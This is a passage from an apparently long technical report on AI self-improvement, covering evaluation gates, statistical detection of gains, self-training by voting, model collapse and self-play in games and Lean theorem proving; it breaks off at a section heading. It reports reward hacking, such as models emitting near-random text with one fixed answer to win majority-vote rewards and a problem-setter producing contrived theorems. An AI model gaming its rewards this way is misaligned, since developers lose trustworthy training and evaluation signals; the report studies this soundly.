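Agents can quickly reach the top score on a small test, which then can't detect further improvement. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested a method that adopted a new version of an agent only if it beat the current version on two or four recent tasks. If the current version solves all of them, no new version can beat it, however good it is. A test can also be too hard to give any information. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), agents revise themselves in nightly sessions, but the smallest model completed too few tasks to begin doing so.

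Someone or something therefore has to supply harder tasks as the system improves. Developers usually do this by building new benchmarks, but a model can also do it through self-play. In R-Zero, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues describe, one copy of a model sets problems at the edge of what another copy can solve, and both copies learn. The problem-setter may settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, so that the solver stops learning anything new.

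Harder tasks also need a verifier that can grade them. A proof checker can check much harder proofs without any change, but a judge of essays may have to improve. Saturation need not limit the signal permanently, because an AI system that could do its developers' research could presumably also write harder tests. However, new tests have to be produced as quickly as the system outgrows the old ones.

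### Detecting small gains

Most tests are much too small to detect the gains that a mature system is likely to make. Telling a 52% success rate from 50% takes about 9,800 tasks per version. This assumes the usual standards, a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good versions (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). The formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

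where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Because the gain appears squared in the denominator, detecting half the gain takes four times as many tasks, or about 39,000 for a rise from 50% to 51%. By the same formula, SICA's 50 bug reports were enough to detect a rise from 50% to 76%, but not much less.

Running both versions on the same tasks helps because chance differences in difficulty then cancel out. Given the variation Hu and Tang measured between versions, detecting a two-point gain would take about 600 to 3,900 tasks, with the fewest needed when a change affects few answers.

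Picking the best of several candidates adds a bias known as the winner's curse. The candidate with the highest score is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score overstates its ability. Hu and Tang generated four rewrites per round and reused tasks to choose among them. The final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on new tasks when they used 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when they used 256.

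More accurate scores did not always lead to more progress. Larger test sets led to bigger real gains in classifying questions but not in mathematics, and none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried beat the usual gate over whole runs. A noisy signal may therefore mislead people about how fast a system is improving even when it barely slows the improvement.

Testing changes on a separate set of tasks, not used to choose them, gives some protection against false gains. During one session in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, an agent's edits seemed to help it complete more tasks, but never by more than two standard errors, a common allowance for chance. The agent then tested the edits on tasks it had set aside, found that the gain did not hold up, and withdrew them.

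### Losses elsewhere

A change can raise the average score while damaging something that used to work. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that edit a document describing how to do their job. When the agents kept every edit that raised the average score, accepted edits made them fail between 2.5% and 42.8% of the problems they could previously solve, depending on the benchmark.

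Wang and colleagues therefore compare versions problem by problem. Suppose one edit fixes 8 problems and breaks none, while another fixes 28 and breaks 20. Both raise the total by 8. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, chance would produce a result at least as good as the first 0.4% of the time and one at least as good as the second about 16% of the time. The comparison reveals the losses and shows which gain is more likely to be real. A gate can then count a broken problem as worse than an unsolved one.

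Small losses can also build up. Suppose a gate lets each new version score up to five points below the current version in any category of task. Each drop looks harmless, but after ten versions a category could be down 50 points. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proposes comparing every candidate with the starting version, or with the best score reached in each category, rather than with the current version.

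They tested these rules on a small language model that revised its own instructions for six kinds of mathematics problem. When the gates used only average accuracy, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, a single edit raised average accuracy from 39% to 61% while accuracy in simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. No category was still more than 20 points below its starting level at the end of a run, so a final test would have missed all these losses. Comparing every category with its starting accuracy prevented them but reduced the average gain from 44 to 37 points.

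Temporary losses may not matter if people use only the final version, but they do matter if every version goes into use or if one of the categories is a safety check. A gate also cannot prevent losses in abilities that nobody measures.

### How verifiers rank

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from most to least reliable. Verifiers lower in the ranking can judge a wider range of tasks.

| Verifier | Examples | Main weakness |
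|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Works only on claims that people can state formally |
| Execution feedback | Test suite, benchmark | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judge | A language model that marks answers | Limited by its own competence, and open to exploitation |
| Intrinsic signal | The model's own confidence | Can be highest for the model's worst mistakes |

According to the survey, the strongest cases of self-improvement use verifiers near the top of the ranking. FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve, which found faster algorithms, both use the top two kinds. Chen and colleagues call this "a qualitative pattern" rather than a measured law. The best verifiers exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where attempts are also easy to repeat, so the pattern doesn't establish how much of the success comes from the verifier. The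 ranking also doesn't measure whether the target is worth pursuing, since a proof checker can establish that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving.

### Proof of benefit

The Gödel machine is the limiting case because it requires a proof that the change itself is beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that works on its task while another part of it searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility it should maximise. The search produces pairs of a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile.

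Such a proof would meet several of the requirements. It involves no sampling noise, and any loss that the utility function covers counts against the change. But if the axioms misstate what people want, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

Some useful changes have short proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine doubles the speed of part of its own proof search, and the time this saves over the machine's lifetime easily outweighs the time needed to make the change. Most changes to a modern AI system are harder to prove useful. Proving that SICA's search tool would help with future bug reports, for example, would require axioms about the bugs programmers will write and about how a language model with billions of weights behaves. Nobody has such axioms, and even with them the search for a proof could take impossibly long. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine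 must ignore any improvement it cannot prove within its time and memory. Even with unlimited resources, some true statements about improvements may have no proof, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Wu and colleagues replace the proof with statistical evidence. Their method caps the probability of ever accepting a change that does not help at, say, 5%, and divides that 5% among all future tests. The first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, and test number k gets 5% / [k(k + 1)]. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets out general conditions for procedures that decide which changes to accept. Over an unlimited series of decisions, the probabilities of accepting a harmful change must have a finite sum, while the probabilities of accepting a helpful one must have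 an infinite sum.

Making the gate stricter over time requires surprisingly few extra tasks. Under a formula from Wu and colleagues, the hundredth test needs about 2.2 times as many tasks as the first to detect the same gain. The larger obstacle is the number of tasks that even the first test needs. Gao and colleagues found that, with 200 validation tasks, one version of this gate never accepted a change and another accepted only three across all their runs. In simulations by Hamm and Zhang, gates with full guarantees accepted one change in 18,000 runs when they had 100 test items in each of six categories. With 20,000 items per category and moderate conflict between categories, a gate that compared each category with its starting score recovered 86% of the gain that noiseless testing would have allowed.

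A guarantee this strict makes sense if one bad change could be catastrophic. When developers can easily reverse changes, the gains only need to outweigh the losses, and a looser standard for accepting changes will usually produce more improvement on the same budget.

### What verification costs

Checking changes to an agent can use more tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, than the work the changes are meant to improve. Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens agents used on a stream of programming and terminal tasks. Three of the self-improvement methods repeatedly proposed changes to the agent and tested them. Verification used 74.8% to 93.6% of the tokens spent on self-improvement, and self-improvement used more tokens than the tasks in every setting. In one setting, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already kept, compared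 with 182 million to do all 89 tasks.

In a much simpler method, the model kept a short note of lessons from recent failures. It revised the note after every four tasks, without testing whether the new version was better. This method matched or exceeded the accuracy of the three more complex methods in every setting and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. Compared with an agent that never changed, it raised accuracy by 4.7 points and used 3.6% more tokens.

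This is good evidence against poor verification but weaker evidence against verification in general. Most of the experiments tested candidates on only four tasks, and some on two, which is far too few to detect a small gain. The methods that did a great deal of checking therefore still didn't get a reliable signal. The streams were also short, with 15 tasks in each programming project, so a good change had little time to make up for the resources spent on it. The note method still used information about which tasks had failed, and a note of limited length may not support improvement for long.

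Time matters as well as money. At five minutes per task, 9,800 tasks take 34 days if one agent does them one after another, or about 49 minutes if a thousand copies work at once. Extra copies cannot shorten the wait for slow real-world feedback, such as a drug's long-term effects.

Testing also costs more as progress becomes more gradual. If each gain is half as large, detecting it takes four times as many tasks, and the same total progress takes twice as many gains, so testing costs eight times as much. Developers can save money by testing several small changes together, but a good overall result may hide a harmful change.

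## How far can a system improve by computing on data it already has?

Computing on existing data can make a system much better at using that data, but it cannot answer a question about the world when the data fit more than one answer. Suppose exactly one of eight compounds cures a disease, and a laboratory's records rule out four of them. No analysis of the records will show which of the other four works, because the records would be the same whichever it was.

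The general result is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let W be an unknown fact about the world, X the data, and Y anything that a system computes from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If all eight compounds start out equally likely, finding the right one takes three bits. The records supply one bit, so no computation on them can supply more. The theorem still holds if the computation involves random choices, as long as these have no connection with W, so it applies to text that a model writes for its own training. X has to include everything the system starts with, even what its weights retain from earlier training.

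### Information that is present but out of reach

A system may be far from using all the information it has. The product of two large primes determines both of them, but finding them can take more computing power than anyone has. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simpler example. A list of n digits contains a single 1, and its position is the answer. A reader with time to check only b of the digits learns, on average,

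log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

bits. A list of eight digits contains three bits, but a reader who checks four of them learns only two on average. Checking the rest adds nothing to the list, yet the reader learns something new.

A language model trained on much of what people have written may likewise have data that imply many results nobody has worked out. Some questions need no information about the world. For example, the best move in a chess position follows from the rules, so only computing power limits the search for it.

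*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary information theory describes this kind of learning badly. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, began with rules and a training method that are simple to write down, and ended with superhuman play and megabytes of learned weights. By the usual measures it gained almost no information, because those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could have worked everything out from the rules.

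Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, assumes limited computing power instead. Take some data X and all the programs that can assign probabilities to X within a time limit T. Describing the data with a program P takes |P| bits for the program itself, plus enough bits to record whatever it fails to predict. P* is the program with the smallest expected total:

P* minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

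The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, which measures the structure that a learner can find in the time available. The other term, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. A string of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives heads and tails equal odds describes it as well as any other. A string of alternating zeros and ones is low in both.

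Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method tracks the loss during training, which measures how badly the network predicts each new piece of data, and takes the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss drops at once, or never drops, the area is small. A long, steady drop gives a large area because the network keeps learning structure in the data. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long, and its estimates correlate well with the simpler ones.

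In one experiment, computation created structure that a model could learn. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned rule 15 completely. They made no progress on rule 30 because they could find no pattern in its output. On rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple and took the same amount of computation, so the value of generated data depends heavily on the process that generates it.

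Rearranging data can also change how much structure a model finds in it. Models that saw the final position of a chess game and then had to predict the moves found more structure than models that saw the moves first, even though the task was harder and their predictions were worse.

The data processing inequality still applies. A model can learn a great deal about rule 54 without learning anything about medicine. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. Someone or something has to judge which results are useful.

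### Training on one's own answers

A model gains nothing by training on everything it writes. If Q is the old model and R is the new one, the expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output and D measures how far R differs from Q. Training can reduce only D, which is zero when R is identical to Q. As Zenil and colleagues point out, the best possible successor is then a copy. To improve, the model has to train on some of its answers and not on others, and the rule that chooses between them is the self-improvement signal.

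The rule for scoring answers can be a vote among them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems without supplying any correct answers. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem in a batch of 16, and a program treated the most common final result for each problem as correct. Answers with that result received a reward of 1, and the others received 0. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model went on to the next 16 problems.

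A system can improve by computing on data it already has because a vote among its answers is often more accurate than a single answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over six wrong results. A vote among 32 of its answers will almost always pick the right one. This is one form of the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a system judges answers better than it produces them.

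An answer can also be easier to check than to find because of the problem itself. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out from their statements who the liars are. With eight people there are 256 possible solutions, but checking one only means comparing it with each person's statement. An obscure date is no easier to check than to recall, because both take the same knowledge.

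*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used these puzzles to compare a model's own verdicts with true answers. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each solution several times. The researchers labelled a solution right or wrong if enough of its verdicts agreed, and dropped it otherwise. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had judged right. In a variant, the model revised the solutions it had rejected and learned from pairs in which it rejected the original and accepted the revision. The researchers trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved by Google's Gemma 3 models of three sizes.

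| Model size | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts, with revision | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion weights | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion weights | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The "own verdicts" column shows the best of four settings for how strongly the verdicts had to agree. With the other three, the smallest model got worse. The largest model gained 87% as much as it did with true answers, so models may need outside answers less as they improve.

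But that result covers only one round, and the advantage of true answers can grow with further training. When the middle model trained on small puzzles and then on larger ones, it reached 44.8% using its own verdicts and 53.3% using true answers. Repeating the training on the small puzzles brought diminishing gains, with best results of 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1% after one, two and three rounds. Gains were even smaller on ordinary mathematics, where verdicts are harder to get right. The same model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one set of competition problems and did not improve on school problems, where it already scored about 89%.

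### Sharpening

Many researchers think this kind of training mainly sharpens abilities a model already has. Suppose each round doubles the odds of the model's most common answer to a problem. If that answer starts at 40%, it rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a version of this for majority voting.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* states that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, and if that answer is wrong, the training rewards a mistake. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the analysis to rewards based on a model's confidence. They conclude that all such methods reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, which helps only where its confidence correlates with correctness.

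Qi and colleagues found evidence for this view. Training a model on its own verdicts made it more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but hardly changed how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The model had mostly become more likely to give good answers it could already produce.

Sharpening can still help a lot. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Greater reliability on short problems could therefore help a model solve longer ones. Qi and colleagues saw some transfer from short problems to longer ones. After training on puzzles with up to five people, the middle model's score on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 20.6%, but using true answers in both stages raised it to 28.2%.

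Sharpening also uses up its own training signal. Once all 32 answers to a problem agree, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing more from the vote. The process can continue if the model's judgement improves along with its answers. Qi and colleagues found that the model's judgement did improve after one round, but not enough to keep the gains from shrinking.

### When agreement stops tracking accuracy

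In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, training on answers chosen by voting at first worked about as well as training on correct answers. On two of three training sets, it matched the best results from correct answers, and on all three it roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on separate tests. On the third and largest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training on correct answers kept bringing gradual gains.

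The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This reward hacking earns the highest possible score because identical answers always agree with the majority. A second training set led to the same failure when training ran longer.

He et al. tested rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers, and with every one, performance rose and then fell. When it fell depended mainly on how well the original model's confidence matched its accuracy, though adjusting the method changed the details. They suggest using the time until failure to test whether a model will respond well to reinforcement learning, since this takes little compute.

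Training on a larger set of problems can also be less stable. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The paper explains that a change that helps with one problem is rewarded only on that problem, while a change that pushes all answers in the same direction, such as a bias towards a particular number, is rewarded on every problem. Blocking that shared change doesn't stabilise training for long, because in a full network the instability moves to another change that affects many problems.

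The damage can spread beyond the training subject. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that failed after being rewarded for confidence on mathematics problems also got worse at programming and general knowledge. Models that failed after being rewarded by majority vote did about as well as before in those subjects, probably because their reasoning stayed largely intact.

A small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop training. This preserves the gains but reintroduces an outside signal. Another option is to train briefly on the few problems at hand. A study by He and colleagues found that training on small sets avoided failure even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong, and that wrong votes could still improve reasoning. Nobody has fully explained when such training works, as *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges. Some reported gains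 may have other causes, such as test problems already in the model's training data.

Stored data can also provide a signal that is independent of the model. He et al. describe methods that hide the next part of an existing text, let the model reason about it, and reward a correct prediction. Because the model didn't write the text, comparing its prediction with the text can reveal its errors. They also report early evidence that rewards based on checking answers keep working where rewards based on the model's confidence fail, provided that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

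### Criticism without a check

A model can also criticise one answer and rewrite it, instead of choosing among several. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) reports the ten-round experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, which used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash and covered 144 sequences of drafts. Edit distance, the share of the text that differs between one draft and the next, fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven.

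Accuracy on arithmetic and programming tasks stayed level or declined slightly as edits fell, so fewer edits did not mean that the drafts had become correct. In half of the sequences, DeVilling added one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual check. The amount of change then rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. The check restarted editing, but this result does not show that it made the answers more accurate. The three models were also small and inexpensive, so the result may not hold for the best current systems.

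Other research supports this. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision improved fluency, style and terminology more than accuracy. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey methods that use written feedback in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, and attribute the problem to blind spots that the critic shares with the writer. A separately trained critic helps, but if a mistake comes from missing knowledge, self-criticism will not reveal what is missing.

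Small models are poor at explaining their mistakes even when given the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights their own faulty reasoning and the correct answer, then prompted them to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. When the models tried again with their hints, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, and longer hints tended to help less. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan limit this conclusion to small models. Unaided criticism may also still help when a model only has to recheck an explicit requirement, such as a word limit.

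### Running the code

*Test-time Recursive Thinking* (Zhuang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can do much better without outside feedback. The model works on each programming problem for eight rounds. In each round, it writes two programs using different strategies, picks the best program so far, compares it with the others, and adds what went wrong to a short list of things to avoid. On 203 hard problems, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 63.5% to 73.9%, and o3's rose from 57.1% to 71.9%. Neither model saw the official tests or the correct solutions.

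To choose between programs, however, the models wrote their own tests and ran them. Without this step, the strategies and notes raised o4-mini's score by 3.0 points and o3's by 4.5. Running tests added another 7.4 points for o4-mini and 10.3 for o3, about 70% of the total gain for each.

Three things contributed to this signal. A computer ran each program, so a crash or a wrong output did not depend on the model's opinion. The instructions told the model to include in its tests the examples from the problem statement, whose correct outputs came from the people who set the problem. The model wrote the remaining tests from its understanding of the problem, so they could repeat its mistakes. On one problem, the programs from the first four rounds passed most of the model's tests but failed the official ones.

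The method is still offline computation, like SICA's benchmark runs. It shows how much a model can gain from existing information when it can check its work in a better way than rereading it. Proof checkers and the rules of games provide similar checks.

The results also count against the idea that models can only become more reliable at what they can already do. The method solved 36 problems on which the model had failed in all ten independent attempts. The method had 16 attempts, so some of these successes may be luck. But with the same number of attempts, it was still two to seven percentage points more likely than independent sampling to succeed at least once.

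By itself, though, the method doesn't complete an improvement cycle, because the weights never change and the notes apply only to the current problem. Developers could make the gains last by training the model on the solutions it selects, or by collecting lessons that apply to many problems, which Zhuang and colleagues suggest as future work. Their other main result, a perfect score in mathematics, comes from tests of 30 problems each. A simple majority vote had already solved all but one or two problems in the 2025 test.

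### Model collapse

Training on generated data can also make a model worse without any reward hacking. Model collapse is the damage that builds up when each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease. A random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not mentioning the disease, and a model that only reproduces what is in a sample without the disease will never mention it.

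Zenil and colleagues calculate how fast diversity disappears when each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous one. They measure diversity as the chance that two random outputs differ, and find that it falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. With 100 samples, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 100 generations. Real models generalise from their samples instead of copying frequencies, so the calculation explains one cause of collapse but doesn't predict how fast a language model would deteriorate.

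Keeping the original data largely prevents models from deteriorating when they train on generated data. Zenil and colleagues cite research in which models deteriorated when developers replaced the original data with generated data, but not when they added generated data to the original. Their own mathematical model helps explain why. If a fixed share of each generation's training comes from the original data, the remaining difference from those data shrinks by that share each generation. At 10%, about 12% of the initial difference is left after 20 generations.

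The share of original data can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole difference, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on never remove more than half of it. This calculation ignores sampling noise, so the number of samples must be large enough to overcome it. A rising proportion of generated text therefore does not by itself show that a model will collapse.

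But in this model, the original data only pull each generation back towards what those data contain, which prevents decline but doesn't provide a way to improve. To improve, the system needs to observe something new or select its generated data by some standard other than resemblance to its earlier output.

### What new observations add

Zenil and colleagues compared self-generated evidence with real observations in a small experiment. A search program saw the first eight digits of a binary sequence and had to identify the rule behind it from 11,250 candidates. It then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds. The experiment had three versions. In the closed version, each new digit was the program's own prediction. In the other two, it was a true digit of the sequence, either from a random position or from the position where the leading candidates disagreed most. The researchers repeated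 this for 48 hidden rules.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Rules identified, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 |
| A true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 42 |
| A true digit where the candidates disagreed most | 100% | 48 |

Guessing would give about 50%. In all three versions, the program chose a rule that agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement could not show which version was learning. The experiment used no language model, and its design largely determined the result. Eight binary digits can distinguish at most 256 possibilities, too few to single out one of 11,250 rules.

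A companion experiment in the same setting increased computation by letting the program consider longer and longer rules, while the observed digits stayed fixed at 16. Averaging the predictions of all the rules that fitted the digits gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 digits. The researchers chose sequences whose opening digits fitted more than one rule, so further search could not reliably find the right one, but another true digit could rule out some of the rules.

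## Why can games, mathematics and code support long self-improvement without new data?

The program in the digit experiment needed more true digits because its data fitted several rules. A chess program doesn't have this problem because the rules of chess fix the legal moves and the winner in every position, including the vast majority that nobody has played. A computer can therefore determine the result of any game by playing it out. Mathematics has the same property when it is written in a formal language, and code comes close, since running a program shows what it does. In these fields, offline computation can produce as many correct judgments as the available computing power allows.

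### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, between −1 and 1, that estimates how the game will end. The network's weights start random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

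Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that lead to positions of high value, and that it hasn't yet tried often. How often the simulations choose each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move from π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the rules give a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

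(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for large weights. The squared term makes v a better forecast of real results. The sum, which runs over all moves, pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it forces checkmate and chooses it in 70% of its simulations. Training then moves the network's probability towards 70%. In similar positions, the search now starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls this amplification. The search plays better than the network alone, the network learns to imitate the search, and a search guided by the new network plays better still. This works because the search applies the rules of the game to positions where the network has only guessed.

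AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million.

AlphaZero also didn't test each new version before using it to generate training games. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used a new version only if it won 55% of its games against the best earlier version. AlphaZero always used the latest weights and still became stronger than a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. When the result of every game can be determined correctly from the rules, testing each version separately may add little.

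### An opponent of equal strength

A player learns little from a result that was almost certain beforehand, even if the result is correct. If x is the chance of winning, x(1 − x) measures how uncertain the result is. It equals 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a training method that uses this formula to choose opponents from a pool of other players. Self-play doesn't require this choice, because the opponent is a copy of the player and improves at the same rate.

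*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training opponents in a card game. An agent trained against its current self won 32.5% of its games against a fixed strategy called Smart, compared with 29.9% for an agent trained only against Smart and 28.8% for one trained against its own earlier versions. The differences are small and the training was short. With longer training, a variety of opponents might produce a more robust player.

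Variety among opponents also protects against going in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that learns to beat its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so each version beats the one before without being any better overall. Playing against a mixture of all earlier versions prevents this, but it uses many games on weak opponents.

### Why progress levels off

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero players of Hex, a board game that is easy to make larger or smaller. A player with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Neumann and Gros (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that in Connect Four and Pentago, the odds of beating a given opponent rose in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.55, so doubling the odds took about 3.5 times as much compute.

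On a fixed stock of chips, total compute grows in proportion to time. If A in the growth equation is the odds of beating a given opponent, an exponent of 0.55 means that r is about −0.8. Hex players improved faster, by 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, which gives an r of about 0.2. Both values are well below 1, so improvement through self-play in these games slowed down from the start. A stronger player produces better training games, but it doesn't make the learning method more efficient or the chips faster.

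In all three games, ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute until the players came close to perfect play, the limit of improvement. Harder games needed more compute to reach that limit. In Hex, each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed by seven.

Skill learned in one game also doesn't transfer to others. Silver and colleagues used a general learning method but trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

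### Proof checkers and the supply of theorems

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step, so a model cannot earn a reward by sounding convincing. But mathematics has no opponent that improves along with the model, and a fixed list of theorems, like any fixed test, stops providing a useful signal once the model can prove most of them. Researchers therefore add a second model to set problems, as in R-Zero.

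In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran such a pair, a problem-setter and a solver, for 200 rounds on 3,323 problems of school to undergraduate level. For each unsolved problem, the problem-setter wrote an easier, related one. The solver attempted every original and new problem eight times, Lean checked the proofs, and the solver trained on correct proofs of the harder problems. If a share s of the attempts at a new problem succeeded, the problem-setter's reward was 1 − s. The reward was zero if the solver never solved the problem or if it was among the easiest 30%.

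With this reward alone, the problem-setter drifted towards contrived theorems. Over 80% of them ended up with conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the original problems, and the average conclusion became almost ten times as long. The solver had far more provable problems to train on, but it solved fewer of the original problems than it did after training on better-chosen ones. This was reward hacking even though the proof checker, Lean, judged the proofs correctly, because difficulty was a poor proxy for usefulness.

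Bailey and colleagues therefore added a guide, an unchanging copy of the model that scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. The problem-setter's reward became the product of the two scores. With the guide, a model of 7 billion weights eventually solved more of the problems than a related model of 671 billion weights did in four attempts at each. Progress still slowed, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at 67.1% of problems solved, compared with 65.5% without the guide. The fitted limits varied by about 1.1%. When the researchers stopped training the problem-setter, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the problem-setter produced and ran short of problems to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaProof also uses a problem-setter that isn't trained further.

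In theory, the supply of provable theorems can grow exponentially. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model mathematics as a network that links two theorems if any prover would succeed on them about equally often. A problem-setter moves at random from known theorems to linked ones, and the prover trains on those. The number of theorems it can prove grows exponentially from round to round if, for every finite group of theorems, a large enough share of the group's links leads outside it. If theorems formed a single long chain, a known stretch would have at most two links leading out, however long it became, so growth would be linear. Chen and Li assume that the condition for exponential growth holds, but whether real mathematics satisfies it is an open question.

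Even then, a growing number of theorems may mean little, because a prover could meet the condition with endless, increasingly complicated sums. Chen and Li propose also counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of something the prover knows. By this measure, six theorems from different fields can count for more than six variations on one theorem. The measure rewards breadth, which is closer to what mathematicians want, but it doesn't identify important theorems.

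People have mostly supplied the judgement about which problems matter. Chen and Li note that language-model systems have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and have helped with open research problems. By late 2026, AI systems had settled several famous open problems. Mathematicians had posed these problems, in some cases many decades earlier, and already agreed that they mattered.

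A proof checker also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Bailey and colleagues started with 5,000 problems that software had translated into Lean. They removed about a third because another model judged them unprovable due to translation errors. A wrong translation that happens to be provable is harder to catch, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

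### A model that sets its own programming problems

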